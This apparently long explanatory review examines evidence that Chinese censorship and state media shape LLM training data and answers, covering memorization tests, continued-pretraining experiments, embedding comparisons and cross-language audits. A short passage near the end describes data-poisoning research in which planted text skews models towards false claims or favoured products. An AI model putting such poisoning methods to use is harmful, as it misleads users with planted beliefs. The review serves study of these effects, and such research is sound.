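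Deletion counts cover only published posts. Keyword filters block some posts before publication, and many people decide not to write at all. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses self-censorship, and they think its most important omissions are probably violence, threats and the silence these produce.

A deletion rate can be misleading, because a low rate may mean that censors are tolerant or that people are afraid to post. Suppose 100 people each want to post one message about a protest on a forum. If 50 keep quiet and moderators delete 10 of the 50 posts, the deletion rate is 20% and the forum has lost 60 of the 100 messages. If 90 keep quiet and moderators delete 1 of the 10 posts, the rate is only 10%, but the forum has lost 91 messages.

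### A classifier for sanitized text

Ahmed and colleagues instead tried to recognise sanitized text by how it reads. They built CensorshipDetector by further training XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on many languages, to classify Chinese text as censored or uncensored. They used 587,819 Baidu Baike articles as examples of censored text and took uncensored examples from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks and whose community has rejected proposals to follow Chinese rules in return for access. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as censored. The team used it to compare chatbots' answers in simplified and traditional Chinese, but someone could also run it on a training corpus.

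Ahmed and colleagues set aside a fifth of the encyclopedia articles for testing, and the classifier sorted 99.98% of them correctly. Most encyclopedia articles are about subjects that censors have little reason to touch, such as villages, beetles and chemical compounds. A classifier that had learned only the signs of censorship could not reliably sort these, so this one must have learned other differences between the two websites, perhaps their stock phrases or the way they arrange an article. Script may have helped too, because Baike uses Simplified characters and the stored text of Chinese Wikipedia mixes Simplified and Traditional. When they describe their training data, Ahmed and colleagues do not mention converting the Wikipedia text to one script.

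To address the worry about style, Ahmed and colleagues also tested the classifier on news articles, a kind of text that was not in its training data. It labelled 2,803 of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored (93%) and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored (87%). Overall, it was right 91% of the time. They argue from this accuracy that the classifier is a reasonable judge of censorship and detects more than differences in style between the two encyclopedias.

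The news test shows that the classifier learned something more general than the layout of an encyclopedia. But the two groups of articles differ in much more than censorship. Chinese state media write in official vocabulary for mainland readers, while the *Times* is a foreign newspaper that publishes many translations from English. A classifier that could only distinguish mainland prose from foreign prose would also pass this test. Uncensored essays by mainland writers, or pro-Beijing articles from newspapers abroad, would be better tests.

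There is also some direct evidence that the classifier responds to things other than censorship. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues asked chatbots about random nouns, after removing any that might be politically sensitive. The classifier still flagged significantly more of the Simplified answers than of the Traditional ones for two of the seven models, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.2. Censorship is unlikely to explain this difference.

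Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the classifier's mistakes matter less when the aim is only to compare two sets of texts. This is fair if the mistakes are equally common in both sets. It would not help anyone who wanted to estimate the sanitized share of a corpus. If the error rates from the news test held, the share of pages that the classifier flagged would be:

flagged share = 0.93 × sanitized share + 0.13 × (1 − sanitized share)

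The detector would flag 13% of a corpus that had no sanitized text. If it flagged half the pages, the true share would be (0.50 − 0.13) ÷ 0.80, or about 46%. This correction relies on error rates from news articles, and the rates for online shops and forums could be very different.

### The same text before and after

A better test would hold the source constant. Ng and colleagues came closer to this by comparing deleted and surviving Weibo posts that contained the same sensitive keywords. On sets with equal numbers of each, their best classifiers were right about 80% of the time for the 2018 posts and 88% for posts from Zhu and colleagues' data. Participants who read 800 of the 2018 posts recognised 24% of the deleted ones and 84% of the survivors, an average of 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

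Deleted posts therefore seem to differ in language from surviving posts on the same platform. They were more negative on average and used more idioms. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Ng and colleagues report the best of many settings they tried, and their classifiers also used each author's number of followers. The deleted and surviving posts were also different texts by different people, so subject and writer could explain some of the result.

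Comparing the same text before and after censorship would remove those differences. Suitable pairs exist because Chinese publishers often cut or alter foreign books in translation. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr, 2023) presents an automatic way to detect such changes. Online translation services could supply more pairs. *Lost in Translation*, a study of five services including Baidu and Microsoft's Bing, found over 10,000 rules that make them leave out a line, a sentence or the whole translation, usually without telling the user.

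A researcher could run CensorshipDetector on a full translation and on the cut version. If the score rose after the cuts, the classifier would be responding to censorship, and the test would show how large a cut has to be to raise the score. If the score stayed about the same even after heavy cuts, the classifier would be responding to style or source.

Such pairs cannot include texts that censors removed completely, because those texts have no later version to classify. But WeChatscope keeps public copies of articles that disappeared. A researcher could search a corpus for wording from these articles and from similar ones that stayed online. Comparing how often each group appears would give a rough measure of how much of this kind of writing censorship keeps out of training data.

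## Have commercial models memorized Chinese state text?

Several GPT and Claude models can finish passages of Chinese state text almost word for word, so at least some of that text was very probably in their training data. Open corpora such as CulturaX cannot show whether commercial models were trained on it, because commercial developers keep their own corpora secret. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the *Nature* paper's team, points out that AI companies could have noticed the state sources and left them out.

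In the second of their six studies, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized Chinese state text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked whether it produced the second half.

### Why models memorize repeated text

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and does not keep copies of its training documents. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text to make the words that came next more likely. A sentence that occurs once usually changes the weights too little for the model to reproduce it later. If the sentence occurs hundreds of times, the changes add up, and the model may become able to continue it from its opening words, which researchers call memorization.

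Official Chinese has many sentences of this kind, because officials and websites keep repeating the Party's fixed expressions. In *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*, the essayist yaqil gives the example of the "Two Establishes", a slogan for which no paraphrase is acceptable. yaqil also cites research that found memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds about as much memorization as going from 10 to 100.

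Researchers cannot recover most training text from a model. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, can reproduce about 1% of its training data. Larger models memorize more, and famous texts are an extreme case. The Decoder reported that researchers from Stanford and Yale recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

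### How the test works

Testing a model on random passages from some 700,000 state-coordinated articles would seldom reveal memorization, even if the model had trained on many of them. Waight and colleagues therefore chose the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorized. They compared the state-coordinated articles with a random sample of other CulturaX pages that scored below 0.1, half the threshold for a match, on the similarity measure from their first study.

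The researchers picked the phrases with lasso regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome from a very large number of clues. It gives each clue a weight but penalises large weights, so most clues end up with a weight of zero and only the most useful remain. Here the clues were twenty-word sequences, and the outcome was whether a document came from the state collection or the other pages. They kept the 1,000 sequences most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of the other pages.

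The team gave each model the first ten words of a phrase. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, so the model nearly always picked the most likely continuation. They then cut its answer to the length of the true ending and measured the edit distance between the two.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, where each change adds, removes or replaces a character. Waight and colleagues divided this number by the length of the longer text, so 0 means an exact copy and 1 means that every character has to change. An answer counted as memorized if it scored below 0.4. One of their examples concerns countries that might learn from China's path to modernisation:

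| | Chinese text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True ending | 希望加快发展又希望保持自身独立性的国家 | countries that want to speed up development and keep their independence |
| Model's ending | 希望发展又希望保持自己独特文化的国家提 | countries that want to develop and keep their own distinctive culture |

The model left out 加快 ("speed up"; two changes), wrote 己 for 身 (one change) and 特文化 for 立性 (three changes), and added 提, the start of another word, at the end (one change). That is seven changes in a text of 19 characters, a ratio of about 0.37. The answer counts as memorized, although the model replaced "independence" with "distinctive culture".

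The limit of 0.4 is therefore lenient, but it has some basis in human judgment. Two research assistants read 110 pairs of true and generated endings from an earlier version of the test and judged whether one looked like a copy of the other. They saw far fewer copies above 0.4 than below it. When the team lowered the limit to 0.2, memorization rates fell by about half.

### What the models completed

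In January 2025 the team tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and each completed state phrases at least as often as comparison phrases. For Claude 3 Opus, yaqil's essay gives rates of about 9% for state phrases and 2% for comparison phrases, but it wrongly describes the completions as verbatim. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, puts the state-phrase rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at roughly 3% to 5%.

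These rates leave out phrases that a model refused to complete, which averaged 63 state phrases and 40 comparison phrases per model. The Claude models in particular often refused because they treated a prompt as too sensitive or as a request for copyrighted text. The team found refusals by searching for 24 expressions typical of them. In a test on hand-labelled answers, this search caught 98.5% of refusals, but about 15% of the answers it flagged were not refusals.

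Excluding refusals changes the completion rate little for a model with an average number of them. If such a model completed 9% of the 937 state phrases it answered, it completed about 84, or 8.4% of the full 1,000. The rate would be less certain for a model that refused much more often.

### Could the models have guessed?

*State Media Influences LLM Responses* asserts that the rate would have been close to zero if the models had not learned the phrases in training. That is plausible for text with unusual wording, but official Chinese is so formulaic that a model might work out an ending from similar sentences. The study did not measure how often this happens. A useful control would be to test a model on official phrases coined after its training ended, which it could complete only by guessing.

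Waight and colleagues did check whether the state phrases were simply more predictable than the others. They searched a random 5% of Chinese CulturaX for the first ten words of each phrase, recorded every ending they found, and calculated the entropy of the endings:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of occurrences that have a particular ending, and the sum runs over the different endings. An opening that always has the same ending has an entropy of 0. One with two equally common endings has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

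The state phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases. Their median entropy was 0.836, compared with 0.00241 for the comparison phrases, and only 6.47% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the others. These figures are rough because the search treated endings that differed by one character as different, but the gap is far too wide to support the idea that the state phrases were easier to guess.

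The same search found the median comparison opening 3,469 times in the sample and the median state opening only 89 times. Comparison phrases were thus far more common and easier to predict, so a model trained on text like CulturaX should have completed more of them than state phrases, but the commercial models did not. The entropy check doesn't solve this problem.

The content of the comparison phrases may explain why. Waight and colleagues print six randomly selected memorized phrases of each kind. Five of the six comparison phrases are disclaimers or copyright notices, such as Sina's statement that publishing an article does not imply endorsement. The sixth is a promise to obey the laws on internet culture. Developers often strip such notices when they clean web pages, so the commercial models may have seen few of them. Another possible explanation is that commercial corpora contain more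 state news than CulturaX does.

Either way, these phrases are a poor stand-in for ordinary Chinese writing. The models completed more state phrases than website disclaimers, but that is weak evidence of how much state text they were trained on compared with, say, independent journalism. Sentences that many independent news sites had reprinted would have made a better comparison.

### Slogans and longer passages

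The state phrases have a different weakness because many are slogans. In the same selection, three of the six contain the long slogan about Xi Jinping's Thought, and two of those three are the same passage shifted by one word. A model that knows one slogan can therefore score on several phrases, so the 1,000 phrases are not independent tests, and the study's margins of error are probably too narrow.

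A model could also learn this slogan from a company notice, a school website or a Taiwanese newspaper that quotes it to mock it. Memorized slogans therefore cannot show what Waight and colleagues wanted to show, that the models had trained on state-coordinated articles and not only on official expressions that had spread across the web.

The team repeated the test with thirty-word phrases, using 900 of each kind. Completion rates were lower overall, as expected, because the models had more text to reproduce. All the models except GPT-3.5 Instruct, which did slightly worse on state phrases, still completed more state phrases than comparison phrases. The difference was clearest for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The longer phrases make lucky guesses less likely, although a thirty-word phrase can still be a string of slogans.

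The best evidence against the objection about slogans comes from a test with three-sentence passages that the team did not select for distinctive wording. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day and drew three consecutive sentences at random from each. They then gave the models the first half of each passage. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 passages, GPT-3.5 Instruct 10, GPT-4o 9, GPT-4 4 and Claude 3 Sonnet 1. Some models completed the same passages, so the 50 completions cover 37 different ones.

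Some of the hits are ordinary news. Given the start of a report on a May 2015 interest rate cut, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all supplied the new one-year rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. Claude 3 Opus completed a notice about a public holiday in September 2015, including the Sunday people had to work to make up for it. Foreign newspapers would seldom have printed the same sentences in Chinese, though they may well have reported the interest rates.

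Other hits are weaker evidence of memorization than they first appear. In four of the 50, the passage is a photo caption followed by an article that opens with the same sentence, so the model could score by copying from its prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet's only hit is one of these. Another eight are messages of condolence from Xi, four about a plane fire in Moscow and four about the 2020 explosion in Beirut. Such messages follow a template, and a model that had seen a few could write most of another. In another hit, GPT-4 named the wrong law but still scored 0.18 because the surrounding sentences were nearly the same.

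Without the captions and condolences, 38 hits remain. Many come from Xi's speeches and Party meeting resolutions, which many websites publish in full, including some outside China, so the hits cannot show that a developer collected a particular newspaper's pages. They are still reasonably strong evidence that long stretches of state-written text reached the training data of at least the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus. If developers tried to filter out such text, they did not remove all of it.

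### Newer models

All five models are now obsolete, so in 2026 the team repeated the phrase test on ten newer ones. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, lists seven from developers outside China: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. The other three, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max, come from Chinese companies. The team used the same 2,000 phrases and limit of 0.4, and found that newer and larger models had memorized more.

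Messing, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, charts the new rates and describes them as substantially higher than the old ones. The rates for state phrases are still at least as high as those for general web text.

Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. Some newer models, notably Gemini, commented in English on the phrase, so the team told all ten newer models to continue the text without comment or translation. The team also let them write up to 256 tokens, up from 64 for the older models.

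The rerun also changed the scoring. The original study compared the true ending only with the start of the model's answer, while the rerun compares it at every position in the answer and keeps the best match. In a 200-character answer, a 19-character ending therefore has 182 chances to match instead of one. A model that simply continues in official style might produce the expected slogan a sentence or two late and still score.

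The team also applied the new scoring to the older models' answers, but those answers were shorter and had fewer places to match. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though some increase is likely because larger models generally memorize more. The comparison between state phrases and web text is less sensitive to these changes, because they apply to both kinds of phrase, but the problem with the disclaimers remains.

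### Why the rate is not a share of the training data

A memorization rate of 9% is a share of 1,000 phrases that the team chose because they were repetitive and typical of state media. It does not mean that 9% of a model's Chinese training text comes from the state. It also cannot be compared with the 1.64% match rate in CulturaX, which is a share of all the Chinese pages in that corpus.

Memorization depends on how often the same text repeats, as well as on how much state text the corpus contains. Suppose one corpus contains a single slogan on 10,000 pages, and another contains 100,000 state articles that share no sentences. A model trained on the first corpus would probably complete the slogan perfectly, while a model trained on the second might complete almost nothing, despite training on far more state text.

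Anthropic probably trained Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on similar data, yet Opus completed 26 of the three-sentence passages and Sonnet only 1. Opus is larger, which may account for most of the difference. The newer models' higher rates therefore do not show that developers now use more state text.

Researchers could make the rates more informative by running the same test on open models of several sizes whose training data is public. They could count how often each phrase occurs in that data and find how many copies a model of a given size needs before it can complete the phrase. For a commercial model of roughly known size, they could then roughly estimate how often the phrases it completed appeared in its training data.

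## Does training on state-written or censored text change a model's answers?

Models built outside China have very probably trained on some Chinese state text, but that text might not affect how they answer political questions. Comparing a model's answers in different languages cannot show whether it does, because texts in two languages differ in much more than state control. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about the war in Ukraine, notes that explaining its results would require changing the training texts and seeing how the answers change. Researchers can do this with smaller models but not with commercial ones.

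### Two encyclopedias compared

This research began in 2021 with Yang and Roberts, who compared word embeddings from the censored Baidu Baike with embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia.

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (300 in this study). An algorithm called word2vec goes through a large collection of text and adjusts each word's numbers until they help predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "purse" and "handbag", end up with similar lists. The algorithm uses no dictionary, so its numbers for "democracy" come only from the words that appear near it in that collection.

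One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yang and Roberts gave each political word a score:

score = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

They then calculated an effect size by dividing the difference between the average scores in the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose words about elections score −0.06 on average in Baike and 0.02 in Wikipedia, and the standard deviation is 0.16. The effect size is −0.08 ÷ 0.16, or −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

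The team used two lists of positive and negative words. One follows the Party's propaganda, with synonyms for stability and prosperity as positive words and synonyms for chaos and decline as negative words. The other comes from a general dictionary of Chinese evaluative words. In the table, a negative number means that Baike's associations are less favourable than Wikipedia's.

| Subject | Stability against chaos | General positive against negative words |
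|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Eighteen of the 20 differences go in the direction Yang and Roberts predicted, although several are too small to rule out chance. Embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way, with effect sizes of 1.39 and 1.22 on words about the Party, for example. An encyclopedia that ordinary users write thus resembles a Party newspaper in how it treats these subjects.

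The results for people whom the Party denounces, such as dissidents, are inconsistent. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baike has too little text about these people for their names to acquire clear associations. Chinese Wikipedia had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people than Baike did, although Baike was 16 times larger. This explanation is plausible, but the team came up with it after seeing the results. The comparison also works only for words that both sets of embeddings contain, so it leaves out the most extreme cases. The team dropped six political words because of this.

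### From associations to headlines

Yang and Roberts next tested whether the associations affect a practical task, sorting news headlines into positive and negative. They trained three kinds of classifier on 2,642 general headlines that people had labelled. They made two versions of each classifier, one using word embeddings from Baike and the other using embeddings from Wikipedia, and kept everything else the same. They then tested the classifiers on 9,204 labelled headlines from Google News that contained the political words.

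The two versions were about equally accurate. With TextCNN, a small neural network and the best of the three classifiers, they were right 82.8% of the time using Baike's embeddings and 81.6% using Wikipedia's. But they made different mistakes. With Baike's embeddings, all three classifiers rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. There was little or no reliable difference for headlines about social control, surveillance or the Party itself.

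One headline said Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. People labeled it positive. Naive Bayes, the simplest classifier, labeled it positive with Wikipedia's embeddings but negative with Baike's. But people labeled a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture negative, and only Baike's version matched that label.

The average gap for headlines about freedom, on the scale of the sentiment labels, was 0.13 with Naive Bayes and 0.04 with TextCNN. A better classifier may therefore offset some of the slant in its embeddings.

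Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Mainland users write Baike, but few of them can reach Chinese Wikipedia, so the two have different writers as well as different rules. They also differ in size, which might affect the results. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which applies the same method to American politics, avoids the size problem by training its liberal and conservative embeddings on the same number of tokens, 69,087,676 each.

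### Training a language model on state news

Embeddings cannot answer questions, so they give only indirect evidence about chatbots. In the third of their six studies, Waight and colleagues experimented on a language model. Ideally they would have trained many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, but that was too expensive. They instead used continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further to predict the next token in new documents.

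They chose Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion weights and had seen too little Chinese to have learned much from Chinese state media. To save computing power, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The weights are arranged in large tables, and LoRA builds the correction to each table by multiplying two narrow ones:

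new weights = original weights + B × A

If the original table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. The team used a rank of 32, which gives B 32 columns and A 32 rows, so together they hold only 320,000 numbers. The correction can shift the model's behaviour, but it can store much less new information than full training could. A rank of 8 produced largely the same results.

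The team trained one copy of the model on scripted Chinese newspaper articles, another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, and a third on a random sample of Chinese CulturaX pages that shared little or no wording with state-coordinated media.

To make the two news collections comparable, the team paired each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length from the same year and on the same broad topic. They dropped the 12.7% of scripted articles that had no match, which left 41,517 articles in each collection. They also put both collections in the same order of topic, year and length. The CulturaX pages matched the scripted articles only in length.

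Each copy then trained on 64 examples at a time for 1,000 steps, or 64,000 examples in all. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so each copy trained on no more than 33 million tokens. Waight and colleagues also call these examples documents, but neither news collection contains that many articles, so some articles must have supplied several examples or been used more than once.

The team saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 examples. They then trained every saved version to follow instructions, using the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. The original Llama 2, given the same training, served as the base model. They asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's and picked the one more favourable to China.

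### What a win rate of 80% means

After further training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave a more favourable answer than the base model to almost 80% of the questions. This figure is a win rate, where 50% means no difference between the two models, according to the team's project page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*.

The win rate measures how often the further-trained model's answer is more favorable to the government than the base model's, not how often it supports the government. If the base model calls China's courts corrupt and the further-trained model calls them corrupt but improving, the second answer wins, although both are critical. A model could therefore win on every question without praising the government. A winning answer may also be more or less accurate than the other.

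The team therefore also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each answer, taken by itself, was positive about its subject. Training on scripted articles raised the share of positive answers more than training on the other texts did, so the scripted articles did more than soften criticism.

Sixty of the 144 questions ask whether one of 12 institutions, such as the legal system or the central bank, is corrupt, democratic, fair, trustworthy or able to serve the people. A model that had learned one stock reply about Chinese institutions could win on dozens of questions, so the margins of error, which were calculated as if the questions were independent, are probably too narrow.

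The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the changes could be. The further-trained models' answers come from the end of training, after 64,000 examples.

| Model | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| Base model | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. |
| Trained on CulturaX pages | Yes. The state is unitary and the Communist Party leads the government. |
| Trained on unscripted news | No. China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
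| Trained on scripted news | No. China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". |

Both models trained on news denied that China is an autocracy, but only the scripted-news model called it a democracy. The pattern was less clear when the models were asked whether local elections in China are fair and just. The base model answered that they are to a certain extent. The scripted-news model answered yes and added that the government severely punishes misconduct. The unscripted-news model also answered yes, but then listed problems, including the need for government approval of candidates. The CulturaX model incorrectly described a multi-party system with free voting, a more flattering answer than the unscripted-news model's. Individual answers vary a lot, so the win rates are better evidence than any one example.

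### Does the scripting itself matter?

All three kinds of text, including CulturaX pages chosen for their lack of state wording, raised the win rate on questions about China, so some of the 80% must come from training on Chinese text in general. Such text may be more favourable to China on average than the English text that made up most of Llama 2's training data, or training on it may change the model's Chinese in ways that the judge happens to rate as favourable.

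The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is more informative, because both come from state-controlled newspapers. Scripted articles had the stronger effect. The effect also seems specific to China, since answers about the other five countries in the test, including Russia and the United States, changed much less.

It is harder to tell why the scripts make a difference. Articles were paired by topics as broad as "local politics" or "business and finance", so a scripted report on a speech by Xi could be paired with an unscripted report on a county budget. The scripted collection may simply have contained more text about national leaders and the political system, the subjects of the 144 questions. If so, unscripted articles about the same leaders might have changed the model's answers nearly as much. Pairing articles about the same event would separate the effect of the wording from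 that of the subject.

The use of GPT-4o as the judge is a smaller concern. The team checked model judges against human labels in a different study but reports no such check for this one. GPT-4o's ratings of what counts as favourable may be skewed, but that would affect all three comparisons. The skew could produce the gap between scripted and unscripted news only if GPT-4o misjudged one model's answers more than the other's.

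### Spillover into other languages

The team also asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in other languages. The effect was strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with Simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, and a model may process these characters through the same weights in both languages. Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese answers changed less. English answers also became more favourable, but by less than the Chinese ones.

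When the team translated the 6,706 post-training instructions into Chinese and repeated the experiment, all three kinds of text had a weaker effect. Commercial developers post-train their models on far more material, some of it probably in Chinese, so the effect may be smaller in commercial products than in the main experiment.

### How far the result carries over

Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, but they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. One important difference is that the experiment trained Llama 2 on the state articles last, and later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary pretraining, state text is scattered among everything else, so later documents can counteract it.

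The model was also small by current standards. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with 8 billion weights, and reached the same conclusions about scripted news and spillover. The result therefore isn't specific to Llama 2, but the team didn't test whether it holds in large models, since the second model is even smaller than the first.

Real training mixtures also contain a much smaller proportion of state-written text than the scripted condition, in which every example was state-written. In CulturaX, 1.64% of Chinese pages match state-coordinated media, and Chinese text makes up 3.60% of the tokens. If matching pages are of average length, they make up about 0.06% of the corpus, and only part of each page is official wording. But CulturaX has 6.3 trillion tokens, so these pages would contain about 3.7 billion, more than a hundred times the number Llama 2 was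 trained on in the experiment. The experiment cannot show whether the proportion or the absolute amount matters more, and the question remains open.

An experiment unrelated to politics suggests that even a small proportion of the training text can change a model's answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They planted text that made up only 0.1% of the total, placing it at random positions rather than at the end. Some of it promoted one product over another or stated false facts, such as that California is larger than Texas. The models still leaned towards the planted claims after post-training.

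That proportion is close to the 0.06% in CulturaX, but the planted text was much more concentrated. It consisted of imitation chats in which an assistant repeatedly gave the desired answer to nearly the same question the researchers later asked. Chinese state text covers thousands of subjects and little of it looks like a chat, so it should have a weaker effect per token on any one answer. However, the Party's fixed expressions provide some of the same repetition.

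### Political text in pretraining

No published experiment appears to have pretrained language models from scratch on different amounts of text from the Chinese state or any other government. Li and colleagues, who compiled the WorldStateMedia dataset, instead gave models state media articles to consult while answering, which changes a model's input but not its weights.

The closest recent parallel comes from American politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) further trained two open Qwen3 models on 52,304 encyclopedia articles. They trained one version of each model on articles from Wikipedia and the other on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values then argued with the models.

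After training on Wikipedia, the model with 8 billion weights was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely to do so. In the model with 32 billion weights, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Because the articles covered the same subjects, differences in subject matter are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison of scripted and unscripted news. The shift was smaller in the larger model, so results from small models may not carry over to commercial ones, though two models are too few to establish a trend. This was again further training of existing models, so the political text came late in their training.

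Another approach is to study models whose complete training data is public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) does this for three model families trained mainly on English. It compares the positions in the training documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' positions on the same issues. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.88), and most of the models already showed the correlation before post-training.

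This fits the idea that models absorb political positions during pretraining. But the training collections took very similar positions on the eight issues, so the study cannot show what would happen if one of them took opposing positions. To test that, researchers would have to vary the training text themselves.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what people intend) from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them. The same design would work with scripted articles, although political opinions may not respond in the same way.

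### Added text and missing text

Nearly all these experiments test the effect of adding text. Waight et al. added state news to the training text of a model that had seen almost none, while Zhang et al. and Tice et al. added documents written for their experiments. Elbouanani et al. compared two accounts of the same subjects. None removed a subject from the training text to see what a model would say without it.

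The study by Yang and Roberts involves both missing text and propaganda, because Baike lacks some pages and has to rely on government media for others. Its results do not show how much each contributes. The only sign of missing text is that dissidents' names have inconsistent associations, which suggests that missing text may affect a model differently from propaganda. A model trained on little text about a dissident may give a vague or erratic answer, while one trained on many denunciations would probably give a hostile one.

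The Llama experiment cannot fill this gap. Its news articles came from mainland newspapers and many of its CulturaX pages probably came from mainland sites, so much of the text in all three conditions had passed through censorship. No condition included uncensored Chinese political writing, such as articles from Taiwanese newspapers. The questions were also all about opinions of institutions, leaders and the political system, and none were about an event that censors have erased.

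Researchers in other fields have tested the effect of removing text from training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, some pretrained on unfiltered text and others on text without certain biological material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes similar experiments that removed medical text but kept related biology. A team could test the effect of censorship in the same way by removing passages about the 1989 protests from uncensored Chinese text and keeping the rest.

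The medical experiments also suggest that models can learn from short passages inside documents about other subjects. Censors who delete every article about a protest may therefore leave enough passing mentions for a model to learn that it happened. Researchers designing a realistic test would have to decide whether to remove those mentions too.

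## Do these models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English?

In the Llama experiment, training on state news changed the model's Chinese answers more than its English ones. If commercial models have learned from similar text, their Chinese answers should be more favourable to China's government than their English ones. Researchers can test this without seeing any training data. Waight and colleagues found such a gap in all four GPT and Claude models they tested in 2023 and 2024, and later in nine newer models.

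### How the audit works

In the fourth of their six studies, the team asked each model the same question in Chinese and in English. They then translated each answer into the other language, so that an answer's language would not show judges which prompt had produced it. This gave two pairs for every question, one entirely in English and one entirely in Chinese. A judge read a pair and chose the answer that reflected more positively on the leader, institution or country the question was about. If the language of the question made no difference, judges would choose the Chinese-prompted answer about half the time.

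Each pair contains one original answer and one translation, and judges may prefer the original because it reads better. The original is the Chinese-prompted answer in one pair and the English-prompted answer in the other, so using both pairs should roughly cancel out this preference. A judge who knows Chinese politics can still recognise official phrases in translation and guess which language the prompt was in.

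The judges also had to pick a winner even when the answers hardly differed. If the Chinese-prompted answer were clearly more favourable in 60% of pairs and the judges guessed on the rest, it would win about 80% of the time. The result therefore measures how often the judges picked one answer as more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

### What human judges chose

The team started with GPT-3.5, which it tested in November 2023 after publicly registering its plan. Seventy of the questions were about China. Of these, 32 were about four institutions, such as the National People's Congress (China's legislature), 21 were about Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping, and 17 were about the country as a whole. Another 191 questions were about other countries and their leaders.

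Nine research assistants judged the answers in March and April 2024. All were fluent in Chinese, and each had grown up in China, taken substantial courses on Chinese politics, or both. The team gave them no written definition of "more positive" and told them to rely on their general political knowledge.

On questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants, or about seven of the nine, chose the Chinese-prompted answer. On the other questions, the average was 52.8%, which Waight and colleagues describe as no different from random guessing. But their supplement shows that the questions about other countries tended to fall into two groups, one in which most assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer and one in which most chose the English-prompted answer. The language of the question seems to affect answers about other countries too, but in both directions, so the average is near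 50%.

### Favourable answers and accurate answers
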